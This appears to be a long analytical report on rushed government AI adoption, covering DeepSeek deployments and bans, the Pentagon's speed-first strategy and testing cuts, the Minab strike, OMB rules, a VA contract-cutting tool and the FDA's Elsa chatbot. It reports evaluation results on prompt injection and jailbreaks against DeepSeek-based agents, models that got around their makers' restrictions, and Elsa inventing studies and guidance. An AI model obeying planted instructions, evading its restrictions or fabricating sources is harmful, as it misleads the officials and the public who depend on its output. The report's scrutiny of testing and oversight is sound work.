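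Hospitals had one good reason to choose DeepSeek, which is that they could run it on their own computers. When an outside company runs the model, a doctor's question about a patient leaves the hospital. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a later multicentre study, calls this a core barrier to clinical use and says that deploying open-weight models locally can remove it. Top hospitals did so. According to *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, the army's General Hospital in Beijing runs R1 on Chinese hardware under a rule that data must stay inside the hospital. Local deployment protects patients' privacy but doesn't make the model's advice correct.

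### The guidelines of October 2025

China's national guidance for government use of AI came out on 10 October 2025, about eight months after Longgang's system started running. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) with the NDRC. The guidelines are a "basic reference" for government departments, not a law, and they do not address hospitals' use of AI in treating patients.

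The guidelines address haste mainly by limiting the number of systems. Provinces may run models centrally and offer them to the governments below. Cities deploy under their province's requirements, while counties and smaller governments should in principle use a higher government's model instead of building their own. Districts such as Longgang rank roughly with counties, so the early adopters of February 2025 did what the guidelines now discourage. With a shared system, one province can pay for thorough testing that fifty counties could not each pay for, but a fault in that system affects all of them.

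The guidelines limit models to a "supportive" role. Departments must warn users about the model's limits, label its output, and review content in services to the public. The acceptable methods include human review, automatic screening, and checking one model's answer against another's, so a city could comply without any official reading a reply before it goes out. Departments must divide responsibility for safety, but the guidelines do not require a named official to answer for each decision a model helped make. Investigators in Michigan applied the software's own rule, so it would have been useful for the guidelines to say what a reviewer must check and when to overrule the model.

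The guidelines are stronger on testing. Before launch, departments should test the algorithms, generated content, functions and connected data, check for security weaknesses, and fix any problems they find. After launch, they should monitor accuracy and audit the logs. The checks before launch are close to pre-deployment testing in the strict sense. But the guidelines set no pass mark, don't require departments to publish results, and set no deadline for running the same tests on systems already in use.

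They also warn against "digital formalism". Formalism is the party's word for work done for show, and the digital kind includes blindly chasing technological leadership, building systems without prior review, and forcing staff to use them. A city may do these things when its party secretary wants DeepSeek quickly. The warning suggests that the two national agencies had seen, or at least expected, a good deal of this. Yet the same document encourages departments to explore AI agents, and it came only six weeks after the AI+ targets.

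### The bans and their grounds

Outside China, governments reacted within days of R1's release:

| Date | Who acted | Legal basis | Scope | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | EU data protection law | DeepSeek's handling of data from users in Italy | Data protection |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan's digital ministry | Rules on products that endanger national cyber security | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data leaving Taiwan; security |
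| 4 February 2025 | Australia's home affairs department | Federal protective security rules | Federal government systems and devices | Security, including foreign access to data |
| February 2025 | South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | Ministries' own decisions | Ministry computers | Data collection and leaks |
| 24 July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Civilian agencies' purchases and systems | Data transfer; possible malware; faults in the app |

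Italy's order was the only one of these aimed at the general public. The companies behind DeepSeek had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. South Korea's privacy regulator also acted to protect ordinary users. On the regulator's recommendation, DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in mid-February 2025, and the app returned in late April after the company revised its privacy policy. The ministries' blocks, reported in The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), were instead meant to protect government information.

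American restrictions were piecemeal at first. The Navy and several states barred DeepSeek from government devices, according to the State of Tennessee's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment*. A law of December 2025 dealt with national security systems used in intelligence. The order for civilian agencies followed in July 2026, a year and a half after R1's release, and became public only in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them at once, or ask for an exception within 60 days on grounds such as an essential mission. Counted from July, the 60 days ended four weeks before the order became public. The order also covers contractors and subcontractors, according to Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Private businesses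 and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

Text typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to servers in China, where the state has wide powers to access companies' systems, so an American official who pastes in a draft contract may be handing it to Chinese intelligence. DHS did not need to show that this had happened, because the law and the location of the servers were enough to establish the risk. Its security grounds were more mixed. It cited research that had found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app, but said only that the models "may contain malware".

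None of the five orders in the table was based mainly on reliability. The closest any of these countries came was in June 2025, when Italy's competition authority opened a consumer protection investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about hallucinations. The case ended after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

### Why banning the app does not reach the model

A city that runs its own copy of R1 sends nothing to DeepSeek. The city chooses the software that runs the downloaded parameters and can disconnect the machine from the internet. The Italian order does not apply to a hospital in Milan that does this, because DeepSeek never receives the patients' data. American cloud companies were also offering R1 on their own servers within days of the first bans. Guangzhou and the Australian government could therefore have agreed about DeepSeek's app and still made opposite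 decisions about DeepSeek, because Guangzhou was mostly using its own copy of R1 instead of the app.

Running the model locally does not address the other two worries, because a model that is easily tricked, or that avoids certain subjects because of its training, behaves the same way on a server in Canberra.

DHS tried to close the gap by including third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that such products are hard to track. A supplier can download the model, train it further, rename it and sell it inside a program for sorting invoices. The agency would have to rely on the supplier to disclose this, and the supplier may have bought that component from somebody else. The concern about servers in China also doesn't justify covering locally run copies, because they do not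 send prompts there. The remaining justification for covering those copies is that the model may contain malware or other flaws, which DHS would need to establish by testing.

### The American evaluation

The US government had tested the models by then. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American AI safety institute, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of test problems. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, and the American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from CAISI's parent body, NIST, reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

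The security results matter more for public services. In simulated tasks, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same model answered 94 per cent of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

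Critics objected to the politics of the evaluation. CAISI did the work under the White House's AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, complains that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and accuses the government of using fear to protect American companies. He is right that a model's weakness against trickery is different from spying, but his objection applies mainly to how people used the evaluation. The findings that NIST lists concern performance, cost, susceptibility and censorship, and do not include a claim that the downloaded weights send data to China. They therefore have little bearing on the data transfers behind most of the bans, but matter more for the copies that Chinese cities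 were running, since an agent built on a local copy could be tricked in the same way.

In 2025 CAISI found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35 per cent lower cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that newer model about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than the most cost-competitive American equivalent on five of seven tests. This makes CAISI look less like an advocate, since an office that only wanted to flatter American companies would probably have left out the cost finding. The 2026 evaluation covers ability and cost, so it does not show whether DeepSeek has fixed the security weaknesses of 2025.

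### Adopted and banned in the same fortnight

Longgang was installing R1 around the time Australia removed DeepSeek from government devices. Neither had published a test of how well the model did the work officials wanted from it. CAISI's results came almost eight months later and measured general ability and resistance to attack. They did not measure how often a hotline in Meizhou misstates pension rules.

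The lack of testing is a more serious failing in the adopters than in the countries that banned DeepSeek, though. Australia needed to know where the text goes and who can demand to see it, which it could find out without running the model. A hospital that wants help with diagnosis needs to know how often the advice is wrong for its own patients, which it can learn only by trying the system on cases where it knows the answer. A hospital that adopted the system too hastily may have given a patient the wrong drug, whereas an overcautious ban would have denied Australian officials one chatbot among many.

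A ban does need technical evidence if it extends to locally run copies, as the American one does. Rivalry makes that evidence harder to weigh. In September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting huge numbers of answers from American models to train their own. The DHS order predates the accusation and does not cite it, but a government with that grievance has more than one reason to want DeepSeek out of its offices. Chinese officials had the opposite incentive, since a Chinese model was easy to approve. If an agency in either country had set out to test R1 for a particular job, its superiors would already have mostly settled the question on other grounds.

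## The Pentagon's AI-first strategy

The American military says openly that it is thinking mainly of foreign rivals, unlike the officials behind China's OpenClaw subsidies and Australia's Robodebt. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent commanders and agency heads a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He writes that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and he orders every part of the department to become "AI-first". He refers to "adversaries" without naming any rival country.

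The order doesn't show whether the Pentagon would have been more careful without a rival, because Hegseth had already begun cutting its testing staff in May 2025 and gave reasons other than competition.

### The case for moving fast

Hegseth tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system reliably does what its makers or users intend. Hegseth does not define the word, but he seems to mean that deploying a model that sometimes misbehaves is better than deploying one late.

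The Pentagon has a serious reason to hurry, because a unit that goes into battle with worse tools than the enemy may lose soldiers, while a bank that delays a new system for six months loses only some money. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats obstacles such as slow testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He had put the trade-off more bluntly in November 2025, according to Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This means accepting that some purchases won't work so that troops aren't sent out without the equipment they need.

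Rapid progress in commercial AI strengthens the argument. If approval takes two years, the department ends up with a thoroughly tested model that is two years old and may well be less accurate and easier to trick than its successor. Hegseth also expects to learn more from use in the field, with feedback "within days not years", than from long trials. He thinks the United States is wasting two decades of data from real operations, an advantage no other military has, because much of it sits in separate databases that developers cannot reach.

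Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor largely leave military power out of their arguments against rushing, so those arguments are weaker for the Pentagon than for a benefits office.

The case is still weaker than Hegseth makes it. It works best for a weapon or planning tool that will soon face a capable enemy, but his strategy covers the whole department. One of its seven "pace-setting projects" gives chatbots to office staff, and a two-month delay there would give an enemy little advantage. Another is developing AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Mistakes in that sequence can kill people, and a faulty targeting tool can also waste missiles and hit the wrong site, so rushing can do military harm too.

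### Thirty days, monthly reports and waivers

The strategy requires the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline will be a primary criterion in choosing future models.

Thirty days is long enough for some tests. The department could test each new model in an afternoon on a fixed set of several thousand questions with known answers. Testing whole systems with their users takes longer. Suppose three suppliers each release a model every three months, so that a new one arrives each month, and a proper trial of a targeting assistant takes ten weeks. Each model would go into use before its trial was half finished. By the time the trial ended, two more models would have arrived, and operators would no longer be using the one tested.

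The seven projects must report their deployment speed to the deputy secretary every month, and each had six months for a first demonstration. The CDAO ranks a longer list of AI efforts by "speed and impact". Hegseth also asks for measures of how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and future funding will depend mainly on these measures. A good measure of mission impact would count mistakes as well as successes. But the strategy requires no monthly report of errors or near misses, so a project leader who takes an extra month to fix a fault will look slow and may get no credit for the repair.

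Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. It therefore cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests for major weapons, which Congress has written into law. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI have less protection because they come from a 2020 memorandum by an earlier defence secretary, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. The department's wider policy on responsible AI rests on another memorandum, from 2021. A waiver would be clear evidence that a check was skipped, but the board does not have to publish its waivers.

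Security checks have taken longer than the Pentagon's public statements suggested. In January Hegseth said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the department's chatbot platform later that month. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it arrived on 31 August, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing. Both products are cleared to handle sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance covers how safely the system stores and processes the data, and is little evidence of whether its answers are right.

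### Fewer people to test weapons

An independent office in the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks whether new weapons work as intended before troops rely on them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractors' support within seven days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. Military Times gives the main figures:

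| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered; 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per post | about 2 | nearly 4 |

The list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for the previous four years. GAO found that some programmes had left the list because they had finished testing, and others because they had been cancelled or merged, so the fall does not mean that 92 programmes missed a test they needed. In other cases the office had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Those decisions may have been sound, but an office with about a third of its former posts also has a reason to make them more often.

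Oversight of fast-track projects is a greater worry. The Pentagon uses a shortened purchasing process for weapons it wants quickly, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 active projects in that process. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. The office's staff warned GAO that the armed services could use such processes to avoid tests the law requires. GAO concluded that more weapons might reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any such case.

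Most of these programmes are for ordinary weapons, so the cuts were not aimed at AI. The cuts still affect AI, because one of the two directorates the office abolished had handled emerging technologies. But the office also set up new units for cyber and space, and staffed them faster than most other units.

Hegseth's order to cut testing projected savings of $300 million a year and promised a more lethal and efficient force. Australia's treasury counted savings in much the same way over Robodebt. Competition with China may have made the cut easier to defend, but thrift and dislike of bureaucracy are enough to explain it.

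### Seven empty posts and a council that stopped meeting

The department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy is called Responsible AI. Its 2022 plan argued that soldiers would adopt AI sooner if they had reason to trust it. Hegseth has since redefined the term as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department, and has said it excludes what he calls social justice.

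GAO published its report on the programme on 14 October 2026. A council meant to settle problems between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with. For example, the Air Force had trouble getting other services' methods while it built its own oversight system. The council now meets again but has no charter, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

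In February 2026, the division that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, and asked each about one use of AI. The answers appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

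- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.
- Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the principles of Responsible AI.

These ten cases were not a random sample, and GAO warned against generalising from them. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Still, the ten cases show that monitoring was uncertain even in uses that an auditor was asking about. A Marine Corps response added that the tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified systems, which presumably host some of the most dangerous uses.

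Most of these failures are older than Hegseth's strategy:

| Weakness | Date |
|---|---|
| CDAO late with its AI policy and the plan for its adoption strategy | Found by November 2024 |
| Council not meeting | Late 2024 to August 2025 |
| Testing office cut | From May 2025 |
| Gaps in the ten cases | Survey of June to August 2025 |
| Seven of ten posts empty | February 2026; posts authorised in 2023 |
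| 29 of 64 lines of work unfinished | April 2026; plan dates from 2022 |

The first finding comes from the department's inspector general (DoD OIG), who said the delay had left other officials unsure what the CDAO was responsible for. GAO had separately recommended that the department work out who belongs to its AI workforce, a recommendation still open in September 2025. Several of these problems began under the Biden administration. The last two figures date from after the strategy, but the backlog had built up over years, and a strategy only weeks or months old could hardly have caused it.

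The strategy demanded speed from an organisation whose checks were already weak. It did nothing to rebuild them and could make them harder to rebuild. According to GAO, the CDAO leads the adoption of AI and also has primary responsibility for overseeing it. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the research and engineering chief instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The same chief set up the board that removes barriers. A CDAO official who wants to delay a system must persuade people whose monthly reports measure how fast it is progressing.

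### GenAI.mil

The most visible result of the push for speed is GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to the department's roughly three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, a month before the strategy made it one of the seven projects. It has grown very fast, though the published figures are hard to reconcile:

| When | Reported number | What it counted |
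|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 80,000 | People in the department using any generative AI |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users" |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | People who have used the platform |
| 22 September 2026 | About 500,000 | People who seem to use it almost every day |
| 24 September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

The June figure comes from *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), and the July figure from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). A senior official gave the first September figures at a conference covered in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). GenAI.mil had half a million near-daily users in September, so it is very unlikely to have had 1.5 million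 daily users in June. The June figure probably counted everyone who had tried the platform. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the 2 million figure two days after an official had said that only 1.7 million people had ever used the platform. The counts may have included different people, or many staff may have just joined. GenAI.mil did not exist yet when the department had 80,000 users, who were mostly using models it had built for itself.

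Even the cautious figure of half a million users is impressive, and people seldom return every day to a tool that does not help them. But a user count does not measure how often the answers were wrong or whether anybody checked them, and it includes anyone who got a false answer and asked again.

Officials have boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congress uses such reports to supervise the department. If a chatbot invents a figure and a hurried official misses it, Congress relies on false information in its oversight. The department could measure this risk by checking every factual claim in a few hundred finished documents against its source.

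The department now plans to put these models on its secret and top-secret networks. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because computing power is short. He wants officials to choose models that suit the job, which would save money and might lead them to test what each model is good for.

### The dispute with Anthropic

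Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to be on GenAI.mil. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for anything it considered lawful. This was in line with its strategy, which requires "any lawful use" wording in all the department's AI contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems.

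An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, and a commander cannot rely on a supplier who might object. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a contract that forbids a use also prevents accidents in that use. When the department removes the supplier's limits, it depends more on its own testers.

In late August 2026 a federal district judge called the designation and the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", Vincent reports. The dispute continued in the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic was also challenging the designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to Bot Mutiny. Claude was not among the models on the platform at the end of August.

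### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, seven weeks after the strategy and on the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and saw reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other death counts range from 156 to at least 168.

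American responsibility for the school strike is well supported, though the US government has not publicly accepted it. Within weeks of the strike, officials told The New York Times that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation had followed and would take months. The role of AI is much less certain, because nearly all the evidence comes from anonymous officials talking to journalists.

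They agree that the intelligence was old. Military records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and in 2019 an American analyst noted the change in a system that was not connected to the main database. Bloomberg reported these last details in September 2026, and China's state broadcaster, CCTV, summarised them.

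The role of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence and helps commanders choose targets, is disputed. Bloomberg's sources said Maven included the school's site among its recommended targets on the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted it too much. Some had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision.

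CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officers bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different officers, but they call for different remedies. If officers ignored warnings, the department needs a rule that stops an unverified target from going forward. If staff wrongly believed that Maven would warn them, testers could have exposed the mistake by putting twenty sites that had become schools or clinics into a practice list and counting how many the software or its users caught.

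Volume probably made either failure more dangerous. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is about one every minute and a half. If one record in a hundred were out of date, about ten of those targets would be wrong. Spending two hours checking each target would take 2,000 hours of work, or one working week for fifty analysts. That is a lot once fighting has begun, but very little compared with the total effort of a war. Washington had some choice over when this war started, so the need to react faster than the enemy cannot explain a failure to check the first day's list in advance.

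Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so suppliers don't build them.

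None of this links the strike to the January strategy. Maven dates from 2017, outdated target data can kill people without any AI, and nobody has shown that the 30-day rule or a waiver affected the attack. Still, the reported failures are the kind a culture of speed would be expected to produce. To determine whether the strategy contributed, an investigator would need to know how Central Command verified targets before 2026 and which steps it left out this time.

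The Pentagon's investigation should answer that, but it had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. CNN reported in July that the department had delayed an intelligence review of the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, asked Hegseth for a publication date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections, which have now passed. The delay does not prove concealment, but other commands that use Maven cannot learn much from what went wrong until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

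### Faster adoption and rigorous testing

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives President Trump issued in June 2026 that gave testing more weight. An executive order of 2 June lets developers of the most advanced models voluntarily submit them for government review before release. A national security memorandum of 6 June tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The memorandum bans using AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans and lets the government drop suppliers that repeatedly act against government policy, a provision Klare links to the quarrel with Anthropic.

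Klare attributes the change to advanced models that had got around their makers' restrictions, the Anthropic dispute, and Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that it alarmed officials. He does not attribute it to Minab. In this case, fear of what AI could do, including in Chinese hands, pushed the government towards more checking, which shows that rivalry does not always encourage haste.

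The department can follow both halves of the June memorandum if it funds both. Faster testing needs more testers, prepared sets of test cases and computers to run them on. Without that money, officials will have to decide which instruction matters more, and speed is already the priority under the January strategy.

There is little sign so far that the new instruction has changed anything. In August an official announcing the new chatbots told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". In September Stanley responded to calls to slow AI development that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The latest staffing figures date from before June, so they cannot show whether the department has begun to hire testers. In October the department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to fill the gaps in the Responsible AI workforce and to give the council a charter. A charter needs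 no new money and hardly any staff, but on 24 October EconoTimes reported that GAO still listed both recommendations as open.

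## AI in US civilian agencies

American civilian agencies also began to speed up their use of AI in 2025, under a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the White House. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued on 3 April 2025, requires agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back AI, but also to apply minimum checks to the uses that OMB calls "high-impact". It does not cover national security systems.

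### What the memorandum requires

A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects things such as people's rights, safety or access to jobs and public services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency can decide that a particular system is not high-impact if an official puts that decision in writing.

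For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment, with realistic outcomes in mind;
- write an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help develop the system reviews and the official who accepts the risk signs;
- monitor performance and harm after the launch;
- train the people who operate the system;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
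- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- take feedback from users and the public.

These checks would have helped many of the people whom Michigan's software accused of fraud. Under the memorandum, an agency must also test a supplier's model by querying it and examining the outputs, even if the agency cannot see inside the model. But OMB does not define a passing result, and the independent reviewer works for the agency that wants the system.

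Agencies had 365 days to comply and then had to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI within the agency, a conflict of interest that also exists at the Pentagon.

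Much of this carried over from the Biden administration. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that OMB kept that administration's chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories. The Biden deadline for similar checks was December 2024, so the new deadline gave agencies sixteen more months.

### Chatbots for a dollar

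In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, made agreements with three AI companies. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. Eric Ueland, an official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), later said that over three quarters of the main agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

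A $1 price removes a budget obstacle and, with it, one of the occasions when somebody normally asks whether a product works. Hardly anyone will ask an official to justify spending $1 on software, as they would for $20 million. The larger costs come later. If 10,000 employees each spend ten minutes a week checking a chatbot's answers, that takes up the time of about 40 full-time staff. The companies can also raise the price once offices have built their work around the product.

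Besides handing out licences, GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that GSA staff test those models with a fixed set of performance tests, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. The tests cover only the models themselves, not how any office uses them.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

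One of the most criticised uses of AI in the period began shortly before the memorandum. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days to save money. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, Sahil Lavingia was assigned to build an AI tool for the review. He was a software engineer with no background in health care or government, and he worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk.

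The investigative newsroom ProPublica described the code in June 2025. The tool had a language model read roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and judge whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The model was instructed to consider whether VA staff could do the work themselves, but was given no information about what those staff could do.

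The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. It valued over a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. ProPublica could not establish how many of those cancellations depended on the tool.

Lavingia admitted there were mistakes and said nobody should simply run his code and follow its output. A VA spokesman defended the exercise as a sensible precedent and said employees reviewed contracts several times before the department cancelled any. Those reviews may well have caught many of the errors. But a reviewer who starts from a list of contracts marked for cancellation has to argue for keeping each one, which is harder under a 30-day deadline.

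No public record describes a test of the tool before it went into use. A useful test would have taken an afternoon, because the department's purchasing records already list each contract's value. Checking the model's figures for a hundred contracts against those records would have exposed the wrong values. The department could also have asked hospital managers whether some contracts they knew well were essential, and compared their answers with the model's.

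The safeguards in M-25-21 might not have covered the tool even if they had been in force, since the department could have argued that its employees made the decisions. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the public inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE, so they would not have revealed the tool either.

### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

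The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines can be sold in the United States. It launched Elsa, a chatbot for its staff, on 2 June 2025, almost a month ahead of schedule, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*. The chatbot was built on Claude. The FDA said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to choose sites for inspection.

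The FDA did some testing first. In RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a report from a society for regulatory professionals, the agency's AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, said that staff in several parts of the agency had tried AI tools and found that they could speed up reviews. The health department, which oversees the FDA, also said that a pilot of Elsa had "markedly improved efficiencies". Neither statement includes an error rate.

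In July 2025 three FDA employees told CNN that the agency's AI system, Elsa, cited studies that did not exist, according to NBC Palm Springs (2025). The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* quotes one employee as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." An FDA reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* had stopped using Elsa for letters to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents. One was so plausible that colleagues searched the agency's network for it.

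The official replies conflicted. In June, Walsh had said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when people use it with documents. He then clarified that this was true only when a user gave it a library of documents and it had to cite them, and that otherwise it could hallucinate like any other language model. Requiring citations does help, because a reviewer can open the source and check whether Elsa has misread it.

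FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said he had not heard the employees' specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. According to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*, the health department called CNN's account "mischaracterized" and blamed disgruntled former staff and people who had never used the current version. But the department told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate", so the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

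The complaints come from a handful of anonymous employees, and other staff told Al-Faruque that Elsa was accurate and helpful. None of these reports shows that an invented study affected the approval of a drug. Still, the health department acknowledges that Elsa can make things up, though how often it does so is unknown. The FDA could find out by giving Elsa 200 questions from finished reviews and looking up every reference in its answers. A program could do most of this by searching medical databases for the titles. Finding real studies that Elsa has misrepresented would take longer and require an expert.

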